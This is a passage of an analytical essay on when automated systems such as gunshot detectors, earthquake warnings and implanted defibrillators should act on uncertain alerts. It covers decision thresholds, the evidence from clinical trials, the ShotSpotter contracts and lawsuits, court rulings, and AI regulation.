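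In August 2016, noise at a single station near Tokyo caused Japan's earthquake warning system to forecast the strongest possible shaking. The public received no warning because public warnings require two stations, and the system cancelled the forecast 15 seconds later when nearby stations detected nothing, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成28年8月1日17時09分頃に発表した緊急地震速報（予報）について* (2016). The agency still sends single-station forecasts to businesses, which use them to stop factory machinery quickly. It is sensible to require more evidence for warning millions of people than for pausing a machine.

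The 2016 fault was in the station's power supply. In *緊急地震速報（予報）の誤情報の発表への対処策について* (2016), the Japan Meteorological Agency promised to discard physically impossible readings and cap the magnitude the system could estimate. As a precaution against the same fault, it also kept 15 other stations with that type of power supply switched off until the fix was ready.

Requiring detections from more stations doesn't help when they all pick up the same misleading event. In June this year, Japan's system forecast a moderate earthquake in the country's northeast that didn't happen. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *配信資料に関するお知らせ* (2026) explains that the stations had detected waves from a magnitude 8.2 earthquake near the Philippines. The stations were working properly, but the software misjudged where the shaking came from.

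On 16 October the same kind of mistake reached the public. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck deep under Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula, and Japan's system estimated its magnitude at 9.9 and issued a warning from Hokkaido to central Japan. An earthquake of that size would have released about four times as much energy as the largest ever recorded. The agency cancelled the warning eight minutes later, and the strongest shaking measured in Japan was level 1, the weakest that people can feel, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

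This time the warning triggered the safety system of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the high-speed line between Tokyo and Osaka, and trains stopped running between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi until about 1 p.m. FNN's *「びっくりした」緊急地震速報取り消しで各地混乱 東海道新幹線が一時運転見合わせ 木原官房長官は予算委出席を一時取り止め* (2026) reported that service was still affected at 2:40 p.m. A false alarm of the largest possible size therefore interrupted service on one of the world's busiest railways for about 20 minutes and caused delays into the afternoon.

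Investigators traced the error to two software faults, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect let the system use one epicentre for the magnitude and another for the shaking. A mistake during an update also let in distant earthquakes that the system should have excluded. It isn't clear why the magnitude cap the agency announced ten years earlier didn't prevent an estimate of 9.9.

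### Where gunshot detection fits

| Automatic action | Evidence behind it | Time for a person to step in | Repetition | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS lowers the nose | One sensor | Seconds | More than 20 times on one flight | Two crashes, 346 deaths |
| Patriot fires | Radar track, plus an identification signal that can fail | About a minute for the Tornado | Each launch is final | The crew of a friendly plane |
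| A train slows or stops | Usually several seismic stations, sometimes with a shared fault | None beforehand, as long as needed afterwards | Usually once per warning | A delay |
| A drone flies to a gunshot alert | Several microphones that pick up the same sound | About 20 seconds in Omaha | Again each time the noise recurs | A wasted flight and unwanted footage |

Gunshot networks need at least three microphones, so unlike MCAS, they can detect a broken sensor by comparing it with the others. The extra microphones also help locate a sound, but they help much less in deciding whether it was a gunshot, because they all pick up the same sound. If somebody sets off a firecracker, every microphone records it, just as Japan's seismometers all picked up the same distant earthquake.

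Repeated false alerts could also be a problem. MCAS kept acting on one bad reading, and a network can keep sending alerts about one harmless source, such as a railway line or a street where people set off fireworks all evening. One wasted trip by a patrol car or drone does little harm, but twenty trips to the same block in a month would put many armed officers or cameras around people who had done nothing. The change that regulators required of Boeing suggests that after police have traced one or two alerts to the same harmless source, the system should wait for a person's approval before responding to the next alert there.

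Gunshot response leaves more time for a human decision than earthquake warnings or implanted defibrillators do. If the false earthquake warning for Carson City had been correct, damaging waves would have reached the city about seven seconds later. That is too little time for a person to check the warning, so the system has to act without approval, as a defibrillator does. On city streets, someone can check a camera while officers are still driving to the scene, so the argument that there is no time for a human decision is weak there, though it is stronger inside a school.

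The train is a good candidate for automation because people can safely leave it slow while they find out what happened. The Patriot crew couldn't safely hold fire if the missile was real, and the 737's pilots couldn't pause near the ground. A drone hovering over a quiet street is more like the train. A school lockdown seems less so, because in the Colorado district it would have kept children behind locked doors until police had gone from site to site.

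None of the three cases depended on machine learning. MCAS and Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, and earthquake warning systems mostly do too. So removing machine learning wouldn't make automatic action safe, but using it makes a mistake harder to repair. Japan's engineers found the two faults behind the magnitude 9.9 warning and fixed them within about a month. ShotSpotter's classifier learned from recordings, and when a classifier like that mistakes a firework for a gun, there may be no faulty line of code to find. Its engineers can retrain it with more recordings of fireworks, but then they have to test it again to see which other sounds it now gets wrong.

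## How sure should a system be before it does something that cannot be undone?

How sure a system should be depends on how much harm the action would do after a false alarm, compared with how much good it would do after a real shooting. If the two are equal, the system should act when the alert is more likely true than false. If the harm would be ten times the good, it should be at least 91% sure. New York's alerts in June 2023 were somewhere between 13% and 95% likely to be real, so for many actions nobody can say whether those alerts were reliable enough.

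### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that an alert is real. B is what the action gains if the alert is real, compared with not acting, and H is the harm it does if the alert is false. On average, acting is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as:

p > H / (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits this rule to two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, who used it to decide when to treat a patient who may not have the disease. B is only the difference that treatment makes to a sick patient. Similarly, if a patrol car would reach a gunshot victim anyway, B includes only what an automatic response adds.

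*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* (Minson, Baltay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a printer whose presses jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. Stopping the presses in time prevents the damage but costs $200 in lost work, so a correct warning saves $800 and a false one loses $200. The printer should therefore stop the presses whenever the chance of strong shaking is above 20%, even if most of the stoppages turn out to be unnecessary.

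The New York figures are easier to use as odds, because acting is worthwhile when p / (1 − p) is greater than H / B. If only the 122 confirmed alerts were real, the odds that an alert was real were 122 to 818, or about 1 to 7. Acting on every alert would then be worthwhile only if a mistake did less than about one seventh as much harm as a correct action did good. If all the unconfirmed alerts were real too, the odds were 893 to 47, and a mistake could do up to 19 times as much harm as a correct action did good.

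Turning a camera towards the spot is worthwhile at either figure, because a wasted look does almost no harm. For any action with a ratio between one seventh and 19, the decision depends on how many of the 771 unconfirmed alerts were real, which nobody has measured.

Actions that could kill somebody probably need more than 95% certainty, which New York's alerts as a whole can't have reached. A system could act only on the clearest sounds, but somebody would have to show that those alerts were correct more often. To be reasonably confident that at least 99% of them were for real gunfire, testers would need to check about 300 against independent proof of what made each sound and find no false alarms.

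Before a system acts against a person, it should also account for the probability that he fired the gun, which can be much lower than the probability that the alert is real. Suppose an alert is 95% likely to be real, and if it is, there is a one in five chance that the man standing near the reported location fired the gun. The chance that an action against him targets the right person is 19%, and even perfect gunshot detection would raise it only to 20%.

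Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the rule assumes the probability and the consequences are independent. This may not hold for police. Officers who hear that an alert is 95% certain may arrive more ready to shoot than if they hear 50%, which makes a false alarm more dangerous.

### Can anyone put a price on a life?

Applying the rule only requires judging how bad one outcome is relative to the other, not putting a price on H or B. This answers the objection, which many people will raise, that H and B can't be numbers when lives are at stake. Minson and colleagues make the same point about earthquake warnings.

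A designer who lets a machine act at 90% certainty is treating a mistake as at most nine times as bad as a correct action is good, even if the designer never states that judgement. The English jurist William Blackstone gave a similar ratio for criminal law in the eighteenth century, when he wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, his ratio means a court should be about 91% sure before it convicts.

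The objection is stronger when the gain and the harm fall on different people. A patient who risks unnecessary treatment might also benefit from it, and can decide how to weigh the two. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' version of the rule, the threshold doubles for a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much. Someone hurt on the street by a machine's mistake doesn't get to make that choice, and may gain nothing when the machine is right.

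Some people believe that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit to others. In the formula, this belief means setting H to infinity, which raises the threshold to 100%. No sensor can provide that certainty, so on this view the machine should never take the action. We can't use the formula to decide whether this belief is right, but people can use it without giving up the belief.

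### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but often a system can wait a minute and find out more.

Economists have studied this problem in decisions about wilderness. A government that floods a valley for a reservoir can't get the old valley back, but one that waits can still flood it next year. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that if people may later learn more about what the valley is worth, there is an extra reason to leave it alone for now, which economists call *quasi-option value*. According to the OECD, this value depends on the decision being uncertain and irreversible and on there being a chance to learn more, so waiting gains nothing if no further information is coming.

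We can add this to the rule. Suppose a camera check will show for certain whether somebody fired a gun, but waiting for it loses a share d of the benefit. If the system waits, it acts only on real alerts and gains p × (1 − d) × B on average. Acting immediately is better only if:

p > H / (H + d × B)

This is the earlier rule, but it counts only the benefit that the delay would destroy. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct action does good, the earlier rule sets the threshold at 50%. With the same stakes, if waiting for the camera would lose 10% of the benefit, the system should be 91% sure before it acts without the camera. If waiting would lose the whole benefit, the threshold is 50% again.

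A real camera sometimes shows only an empty pavement, so waiting for its footage is worth less than in this example. Waiting is also worth less when the action can be undone. The system can then act and correct itself later, so H is only the harm done before the correction.

### When to stop gathering evidence

A system that waits for more evidence needs a rule for when to stop. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes one. The system keeps a running score that starts at 1, and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. It acts if the score reaches an upper limit, dismisses the alert if the score falls to a lower limit, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence.

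The limits depend on the error rates that the designer will accept:

upper limit = (1 − α) / β for equal error rates, and in general (1 − β) / α

lower limit = β / (1 − α)

Here α is the share of harmless sounds on which the system would act, and β is the share of real gunshots it would dismiss. If both are 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19.

Suppose each witness or camera view multiplies the score by 4 if it points to gunfire and divides it by 4 if it doesn't. Two that point to gunfire bring the score to 16, which isn't enough to act on. If a third does too, the score reaches 64 and the system acts. If the third doesn't, the score drops back to 4 and the search continues.

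This test uses evidence very efficiently. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) explain in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that with exactly the right limits, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. But the right limits are hard to calculate, and the simple formulas above only approximate them because they assume that the score lands exactly on a limit. In the example, it jumped from 16 to 64. Limits of 20 and 1/20 guarantee that both error rates stay at or below 5%, although the test may then need more evidence than necessary.

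Even with a good formula, the error rates need checking in practice. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) applies Wald's limits to online experiments, which compare versions of a product on its users. In one set of simulations, the false positive rate had to be set at 7.7% to get an actual rate of 5%. That test was stricter than the formula suggested, but a different design could easily produce more false positives than the formula suggests.

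Wald's procedure also has no deadline. The evidence may still be inconclusive when time runs out, so the designer has to choose in advance what happens then. If the action is irreversible, the system should usually leave the decision to a person by default.

### What a second sensor adds

Start with New York's lower figure, a 13% chance that an alert is real. A second sensor then reports gunfire. It detects 95% of real gunshots and wrongly reports 5% of harmless sounds, so its likelihood ratio is 19, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the microphones' mistakes. By Bayes's rule, the odds become:

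13/87 × 19 = 247/87, or 74%

A third sensor that is just as good and just as independent also reports gunfire:

247/87 × 19 = 4,693/87, or 98%

So two good pieces of evidence can turn a poor alert into a fairly reliable one. They can also show that the alert is probably false. If the second sensor had reported no gunfire, the probability would have fallen from 13% to less than 1%.

The 74% also shows how easy it is to misread Wald's error rates. A likelihood ratio of 19 just reaches his upper limit when α and β are both 5%, but about a quarter of the actions taken at that point would be mistakes, because the probability of real gunfire started at only 13%. Raising it to 99% would take a combined likelihood ratio of about 660.

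These figures are much lower if the same fireworks set off all the sensors. Suppose the extra sensors are two more microphones. They still report 95% of gunshots, but the harmless sounds have already set off one microphone, so the new ones wrongly report 80% of them. Each then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2. The first raises the probability of a gunshot from 13% to 15%, and the second raises it to 17%.

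Adding more microphones wouldn't solve this. Suppose just 2% of the harmless sounds behind New York's alerts are firecrackers that no microphone can distinguish from gunshots. Even if a thousand microphones all detect a gunshot, their combined likelihood ratio can't be higher than 1 / 0.02, or 50, so the probability that it was a gunshot can't rise above 88%.

Engineers can try to filter out shared errors, but only the ones they anticipate. USGS had safeguards against bad signals before the false Carson City alert, but they didn't prevent it.

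A 911 call would help more than another microphone, but it would not be enough by itself to justify an action that can't be undone. In Durham, confirmed alerts were about four times as likely as unconfirmed ones to be accompanied by a call. The ratio for real and false alerts isn't quite the same, but if we use four as an approximation, a call raises the probability that an alert is real from 13% to only 37%.

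### Defibrillators that waited longer

Implanted defibrillators already make this kind of decision without human approval. The device monitors a patient's heartbeat and can give an electric shock within seconds of detecting a dangerously fast rhythm. It can also mistake a harmless fast rhythm for a deadly one.

Doctors used to think implantable defibrillators had to react quickly and at fairly low heart rates to prevent sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. They knew this caused unnecessary shocks but thought the speed was worth it.

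A trial called MADIT-RIT tested that belief in 1,500 patients who were at risk of a cardiac arrest. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) describes the design. Researchers assigned patients at random to one of three settings:

| Setting | When the device began treatment |
|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, or 1 second at 200 or more |
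| High rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more; no treatment below that |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more |

In all three groups, the device first delivered a burst of rapid, painless pulses, known as pacing, and gave a shock only if the pacing failed. An independent panel judged whether each treatment was appropriate.

Compared with conventional settings, the rate of first inappropriate treatments was 79% lower with the high-rate setting and 76% lower with the delayed one. Most of the difference was in pacing, but the count for inappropriate shocks also fell, from 31 with conventional settings to 14 with the high-rate setting and 15 with the delayed one. Even the count for appropriate pacing fell, from 111 to 38 and 20, respectively. Many of the slower abnormal rhythms apparently ended on their own, so the conventional devices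 had been treating real events that didn't need treatment.

The death rate was 55% lower with the high-rate setting and 44% lower with the delayed setting, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Fainting, the obvious danger of waiting too long, didn't increase significantly. But the trial couldn't rule out a large increase, since the confidence interval for the high-rate group ran from 29% less fainting to about two and a half times as much.

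The mortality result rests on only 71 deaths over an average follow-up of 1.4 years, according to Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*. They also found that patients who received inappropriate treatment had 2.6 times the risk of death. Some of that may be because sicker hearts trigger the device more often, but this can't easily explain the difference between randomly assigned groups. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial. The American College of Cardiology cautioned in an early summary, *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012), that the results needed further study.

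*Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) combined six studies, including MADIT-RIT, with 7,687 patients in total, and found 30% lower mortality with more cautious defibrillator settings. In the four randomised trials alone, the reduction was 26%. Fainting rates again did not differ significantly. According to De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, cautious settings are now standard.

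Stuart's news report on the trial, *AHA*, quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". He accepted that devices would then miss some important arrhythmias, but thought more patients would survive overall.

The trial is strong evidence that a machine can do better by acting less often and later, even when lives depend on it, but we can't use it to decide how long a gunshot system should wait. A heart keeps beating, so an abnormal rhythm that has lasted a minute is more likely to need treatment than one that has lasted two seconds. A gunshot is over almost immediately, so waiting adds nothing to the microphone's recording of it, and any further evidence has to come from another source.

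Wearable defibrillators do use another source of evidence, because the wearer can press a button to stop a shock before it happens. De Sensi and colleagues describe a European study of 781 wearers, in which 22 people stopped 47 shocks this way. In 24 of the 47 cases, the device had correctly detected a dangerous type of rhythm, but the wearer was still conscious, which the device couldn't tell from the heartbeat alone. If the wearer has fainted and doesn't respond, the device gives the shock. That default is sensible for a device meant to rescue unconscious people, but a machine that might injure a stranger should not act if it gets no response.

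### Taking reversible steps first

A *graded response* matches each action to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence triggers only reversible steps. Doctors work in a similar way. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats the patient above the higher one.

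For gunshot alerts, the steps might look like this. The ratios of harm to benefit are invented, and the thresholds follow from them:

| Step | H / B | Certainty needed | Worth it at 13%? | Worth it at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a nearby camera | 1/50 | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Launch a drone | 1/20 | 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Send a patrol car without sirens | 1/10 | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Lock a nearby school's doors | 1 | 50% | No | Yes |
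| Use force that could kill | 100 | 99% | No | No |

With these ratios, a city could take the first three steps without knowing how many of its unconfirmed alerts were real. The camera and the drone might then provide the evidence needed for the later steps. If they showed nothing suspicious, the system could end its response.

The main danger is that a response escalates without new evidence. Sending a drone or officers doesn't make it more likely that the sound was gunfire. Each step should require its own evidence, with a record of what it was, so that the same bang isn't counted twice.

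A mild first step can also make things worse. The American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD–Systematic Evaluation of ATP* (2024) describes a trial of 2,595 defibrillator patients. Half had devices that tried one burst of pacing before a shock, and half had devices that only gave shocks. After five years, 14.6% of the pacing group had received a shock, compared with 19.4% of the shock-only group. But the total number of shocks wasn't significantly lower, and the pacing group had more than twice the rate of clusters of dangerous rhythms. Pacing stopped the abnormal rhythm 54% of the time and sped it up 3.7% of the time.

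The trial found no significant difference in deaths, so pacing first may still be reasonable. But it shows why even a step that looks harmless needs testing. A drone overhead might frighten a gunman into running, or draw a crowd towards him.

### When acting fast is right

For cheap actions, demanding certainty can be a serious mistake. Minson and colleagues simulated 10 million earthquakes in California with an imaginary warning system that knew each earthquake's size and location perfectly. They considered somebody for whom damage would cost 100 times as much as taking precautions. If this person acted only when damage was more likely than not, the warnings cut their losses by 28%. If they acted whenever the chance was at least 5%, their losses fell by 80%, even though 79% of the alerts were false. (The break-even rule puts the best threshold lower still, at 1%.)

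Requiring 90% certainty would have reduced false alerts to 6%, but the system would have missed 98% of the damaging earthquakes. It therefore makes sense for people to get under a desk on very weak evidence, since doing so takes only a few seconds. Minson and colleagues don't recommend acting on such weak evidence at a nuclear power station, where an emergency shutdown can cost more than $250 million.

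Speed is a good argument for an irreversible action only if waiting would lose most of the benefit, meaning that d in the formula is close to 1. That is plausible for a missile a few seconds from its target, but the defibrillator trials show that even experts can overestimate how much speed helps. With gunfire, researchers would need to measure how many more people survive when a response comes a minute sooner. The Camden study found no significant difference in deaths.

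## Who answers for a false alarm?

So far, hardly anyone answers for a false alarm. New York's contract makes SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, pay for missed gunfire but not for false alerts. Chicago has agreed to pay $590,000 to end two lawsuits over an arrest and stops linked to ShotSpotter, and none of that money came from the company. Judges have limited what officers may do based on an alert. The clearest action by an American regulator concerned advertising for a weapons scanner rather than a gunshot detector.

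### A penalty for misses only

Under the contract that the New York City Comptroller audited, SoundThinking owes the city a credit worth two weeks of a borough's fees if ShotSpotter scores below 90% there in at least two months of a quarter. In Manhattan, ShotSpotter fell short in April, June, July and September 2022, so the company owed two credits if the contract counts calendar quarters. It also fell short in January, February, March and December, but those months wouldn't add a credit, because the target took effect only in March and one bad month in a quarter isn't enough. It isn't clear whether the police claimed the credits.

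Even if every borough failed in every quarter, the credits would come to eight weeks of fees a year, or about 15% of the price.

A false alarm costs the company nothing under this clause, and it even raises the score. The break-even rule shows what that rewards. If a city charged m for each miss and f for each false alarm, the vendor would save money by sending an alert whenever the probability of gunfire was above:

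f / (f + m)

If a false alarm cost the vendor a ninth as much as a miss, the vendor would send any alert that was more than 10% likely to be real. New York set f, the cost of a false alarm, to zero, so the vendor's cheapest policy is to send every alert. SoundThinking's reviewers nevertheless dismiss most of the sounds. The contract doesn't give the company a reason to do this, but its reputation does, since it would soon lose the customer if it sent police to every loud noise.

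The auditors asked the police to develop a standard that accounts for unconfirmed alerts. The police replied that they were open to one but that the auditors hadn't recommended any, which is a fair complaint. The New York City Comptroller's *NYPD’s ShotSpotter Gunshot-Detection System* (2024) counts this reply as a rejection, although the office's one-page summary, *NYPD’s Oversight of ShotSpotter Technology* (2024), records that the police neither agreed nor disagreed. The police did agree to enforce SoundThinking's 90% target more strictly, but false alarms improve the score used to measure it.

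Brad Lander, then the comptroller, came closer to a usable standard in an interview with Smart Cities Dive. He wanted the next contract to reduce the fee if, for example, more than half of all alerts weren't linked to a confirmed shooting. That would have cut the fee in every month the auditors examined, because police never confirmed more than 20% of alerts.

The proposal has two weaknesses. Police officers decide whether an alert counts as confirmed, so the city would pay less if they searched badly. The company would also have a reason to withhold alerts for one or two shots, even when its reviewers were sure, because police confirm fewer of those. A fairer clause would base the fee on a random sample of alerts that an independent party has checked, and would charge the company for both false alarms and missed gunfire.

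### A refusal over paperwork

In February 2025 the office of New York City Comptroller Lander refused to register the contract's renewal. The renewal was supposed to last three years, but the new agreement added an option for a fourth at a higher fee. The police had also signed it without the legal approvals that the changes required. Lander said the audit wasn't a factor in the refusal, because his office can check only whether an agency followed the procurement rules.

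SoundThinking replied that the police had asked for the extra year, and it called the problem an "easily reconcilable technicality". It also disputed the claim that the contract had no penalties for poor performance. Lander's office had made a narrower claim, that the contract had no penalties for false positives, and the company's reply didn't address that.

The company was right that the problem was easy to fix. Thirteen days after the refusal, it announced a three-year renewal worth about $21.8 million (SoundThinking, 2025). It still described its obligation as a 90% accuracy rate, and said it had averaged 94% in 2024. The renewed contract therefore seems to use the same score that the auditors had criticised.

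At the end of that year, the New York City Comptroller's *Report to the Mayor and City Council on City Comptroller Audit Operations* (2025) listed what the office's audits had changed. After an audit of the city's ferries, for example, the administration brought in new fares. For ShotSpotter, the report mentions a national award for the auditors and a contribution to the national debate, but no change to the contract. It also says that ShotSpotter identified "actual shootings" 13% of the time, a figure that again counts every unconfirmed alert as false.

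### What would 95% accuracy mean in Chicago?

Chicago could write a better contract, because it is choosing a new system. The City of Chicago's *Request for Proposals (RFP) for Gun Violence Detection Technology* (2025) invited bids in February 2025, and nine firms responded, including SoundThinking. According to WTTW News' *Critics Ratchet Up Pressure on Johnson to Award New Contract*, the system must cover the whole city and report incidents within 60 seconds with 95% accuracy. The city's public listing doesn't define accuracy, and some possible definitions are very easy to meet:

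| If accuracy means the share of | A bidder could reach 95% by |
|---|---|
| Gunshots that the system reports | Sending an alert for almost every loud noise |
| Sounds that the system classifies correctly | Never sending an alert, if only 1 sound in 100 is gunfire |
| Alerts that customers don't dispute | Having customers who rarely complain |
| Alerts with the right location | Locating fireworks precisely |
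| Alerts that are real | Raising almost no false alarms |

Only the last definition would protect people from false alarms, and it is very hard to meet. In the invented district with 10 gunshots in 1,000 loud sounds, a system that caught 95% of the gunshots could raise an average of only 0.5 false alarms per 1,000 loud sounds, which is a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,000. Covering the whole city makes this harder, because gunshots are probably a smaller share of loud sounds in the calmer districts that never had ShotSpotter.

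The contract would also have to specify how the city will measure accuracy. New York's records are compatible with a precision of 13% or 95%, so the city could not have enforced a promise of 95%. Chicago's old contract had a performance threshold too, but a 2024 investigation by the *Weekly* and Type Investigations found that ShotSpotter routinely failed to detect shootings in its coverage area.

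The city's planned trial might provide better evidence. *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (WTTW News, 2026) reported on 20 October that the trial would start within two weeks in six police districts. Sharla Roberts, the chief procurement officer, wrote that it would let officials "independently evaluate vendors' claims". Reed (2026) reported in *Gunshot detection tech’s future on Chicago ballots as Johnson pushes pilot* that the trial still hadn't started on 2 November. The next day, voters were asked whether to restart technology "that informs first responders when gunshots are detected", a description that doesn't mention false alarms.

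The plan has since changed again, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. CBS News' *Chicago public safety technology pilot program could include AI-powered gun detection system* reports that it could now include an AI system already in use at Navy Pier, a tourist attraction. That system looks for guns instead of listening for shots, so the city can't use a single accuracy figure to compare it with gunshot detectors.

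The timing is also a problem, because the council's 30-day deadline, which Lum reported, runs out on 18 December and the trial isn't likely to begin before next year. If Roberts awards a contract by the deadline, the city will have chosen a system before testing it. She can instead explain the delay, and a trial that measures false alarms would be a good reason for it.

### The case against Michael Williams

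On 31 May 2020, during the unrest that followed George Floyd's murder, 65-year-old Michael Williams was giving a neighbour, 25-year-old Safarian Herring, a lift when Herring was shot dead. Williams told police that the shot had come through an open window. Police concluded that Williams had fired it inside the car, and they relied on a ShotSpotter alert to reach that conclusion, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. They arrested him in August. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the charge in July 2021 at the prosecutors' request.

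Someone had fired a gun, so even an accurate alert couldn't have shown whether Williams had done it. ShotSpotter warned the Chicago police in its contract that in most cases they couldn't rely on its system to detect shots inside vehicles. The system probably shouldn't have detected a shot fired inside the car, so the alert fitted Williams's account at least as well as the prosecutors'.

SoundThinking (2026) says that ShotSpotter "identifies gunfire, not individuals" and that police and prosecutors alone decide whom to arrest and charge. It points out that police arrested Williams nearly three months after the alert and that the arrest report doesn't mention ShotSpotter. This shows that the alert didn't lead officers to arrest him on the spot, but the data could still have played a part in the case they built afterwards. SoundThinking also believes it brought about Williams's release by telling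 prosecutors that ShotSpotter isn't designed to detect gunfire in an enclosed vehicle, which suggests that the data did play a part.

If that account is right, the company deserves credit for speaking up. But the same warning was already in the contract, so police could have known about it before they arrested him.

Williams sued the city, but not SoundThinking, in July 2022 and asked a federal judge to ban the city's use of ShotSpotter. Before trial, the city offered him $500,000 under a federal rule that lets a defendant offer to have a judgment entered against it, and he accepted. The city's lawyers say the judgment includes no finding that his claims were valid or that the city was responsible. Chicago's council normally has to approve settlements above $100,000, but this kind of judgment didn't need its approval.

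The payment came more than four and a half years after the dismissal. Taxpayers funded both the payment and Chicago's use of ShotSpotter, which cost about as much every three weeks.

### Can police stop somebody because of an alert?

American police can briefly stop a person if they have "reasonable suspicion", meaning specific facts that point to a crime. This standard requires more than a hunch but less evidence than an arrest does, and courts don't define it as a percentage. The best-known ruling on gunshot alerts is *United States v. Rickmon*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2020.

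An officer in Peoria, Illinois, was driving to the address given in two ShotSpotter alerts when he stopped a car coming from that direction. Terrill Rickmon, a passenger, had been shot in the leg, and police found a gun in the car. The court upheld the stop, with one judge dissenting, because of the alerts and the other circumstances together. Residents had also called 911, there was hardly any traffic that early in the morning, and the officer met the car near the address within minutes. The majority compared an alert to an anonymous tip and doubted that one alert alone would have been enough.

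Comparing an alert to a tip may overstate the alert's value, since Durham's police found evidence more often after residents' calls than after alerts. A caller can also describe a person or a car.

Other courts have also looked for facts beyond the gunfire. In *United States v. Jones* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the stop of a man who was the only person officers saw when they reached the site very soon after an alert. But in *United States v. Curry* (2020), another appeals court rejected the stop of a man in Richmond, Virginia, even though the officers had heard the shots themselves and arrived in under a minute. Several men were walking in the area, and nothing pointed to him in particular. Being certain that shots were fired therefore doesn't make up for having no evidence against the person stopped.

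The usual remedy for an illegal stop is that prosecutors can't use what the police found. This helps someone caught with a gun, but not someone who had nothing. Police found no gun in at least 673 of the 825 Chicago alerts that led to a pat-down. Most of the people searched had no evidence to exclude and could only file a complaint or sue. Two men sued over stops based on alerts, and the city agreed to pay $90,000.

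### Can a jury hear about an alert?

Before a jury hears scientific evidence, a judge may have to decide whether the method is sound. In some states, the judge asks whether experts in the field generally accept the method, while in others the judge also considers testing, error rates and published research.

Courts have disagreed about admitting ShotSpotter evidence. In *State v. Hill* (2014), Nebraska's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to let a jury hear it. In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing on the method's acceptance before admitting such evidence. Neither ruling settles how often alerts are false. An expert may be able to show that a particular recording contains gunshots even if most alerts come from fireworks, so a judge could reasonably admit that evidence without knowing the false alarm rate.

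Williams's lawyers had asked for such a hearing in Chicago, but prosecutors dropped the case, so the court never ruled on the method. A dismissal like this is good for the defendant, but the next defendant has to challenge the method from the beginning. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, without a trial to test the evidence.

### What regulators can reach

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and stadiums, had exaggerated how well its scanners found weapons and ignored harmless things. In one school, a scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, while scanners elsewhere had flagged laptops and water bottles. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine.

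The right to cancel is a stronger remedy than New York's two weeks of fees. But the action was about deceptive marketing, and a company that admitted most of its alerts were false wouldn't be deceiving anyone. This kind of law can, however, make vendors produce evidence for what buyers will take a figure to mean. A city that reads "97% accurate" will probably think 97% of alerts are real, and customers' complaints can't establish that.

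The European Union's AI Act goes further, by setting duties for "high-risk" systems. Its list of these includes AI used to dispatch police and other emergency services or to set their priorities. The list doesn't name gunshot detectors, but a network that sends officers to a sound would probably fit. A vendor might argue that its software only does preparatory work for a human decision, which can take a system out of the category. That argument would be hard to defend where police send a car to every alert.

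For high-risk systems, the Act requires three things that matter here:

- The system must log events automatically, and the vendor and the user must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- People must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and must be aware of the tendency to over-rely on it.
- The vendor must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if somebody may have died because of the system.

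An ordinary false alarm wouldn't count as a serious incident, because the term covers harms such as death, serious injury and breaches of fundamental rights. So a regulator might hear about an officer who shot a boy who had fireworks, but not about the hundreds of false alerts that made such a mistake likely. Six months of logs is also short, given that Williams was in jail for longer than that.

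These duties were set to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Act covers systems sold or used in the EU, so it wouldn't help people in New York or Chicago.

In 2024 the White House budget office's AI rules for federal agencies listed gunshot detection by law enforcement among the uses presumed to affect people's rights. In April 2025 the office replaced those rules with a policy that covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems in advance, monitor them, train the people who use them and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply or stop using the system, though agency officials can grant waivers. The policy doesn't bind city police departments, which are the main buyers of gunshot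 detectors.
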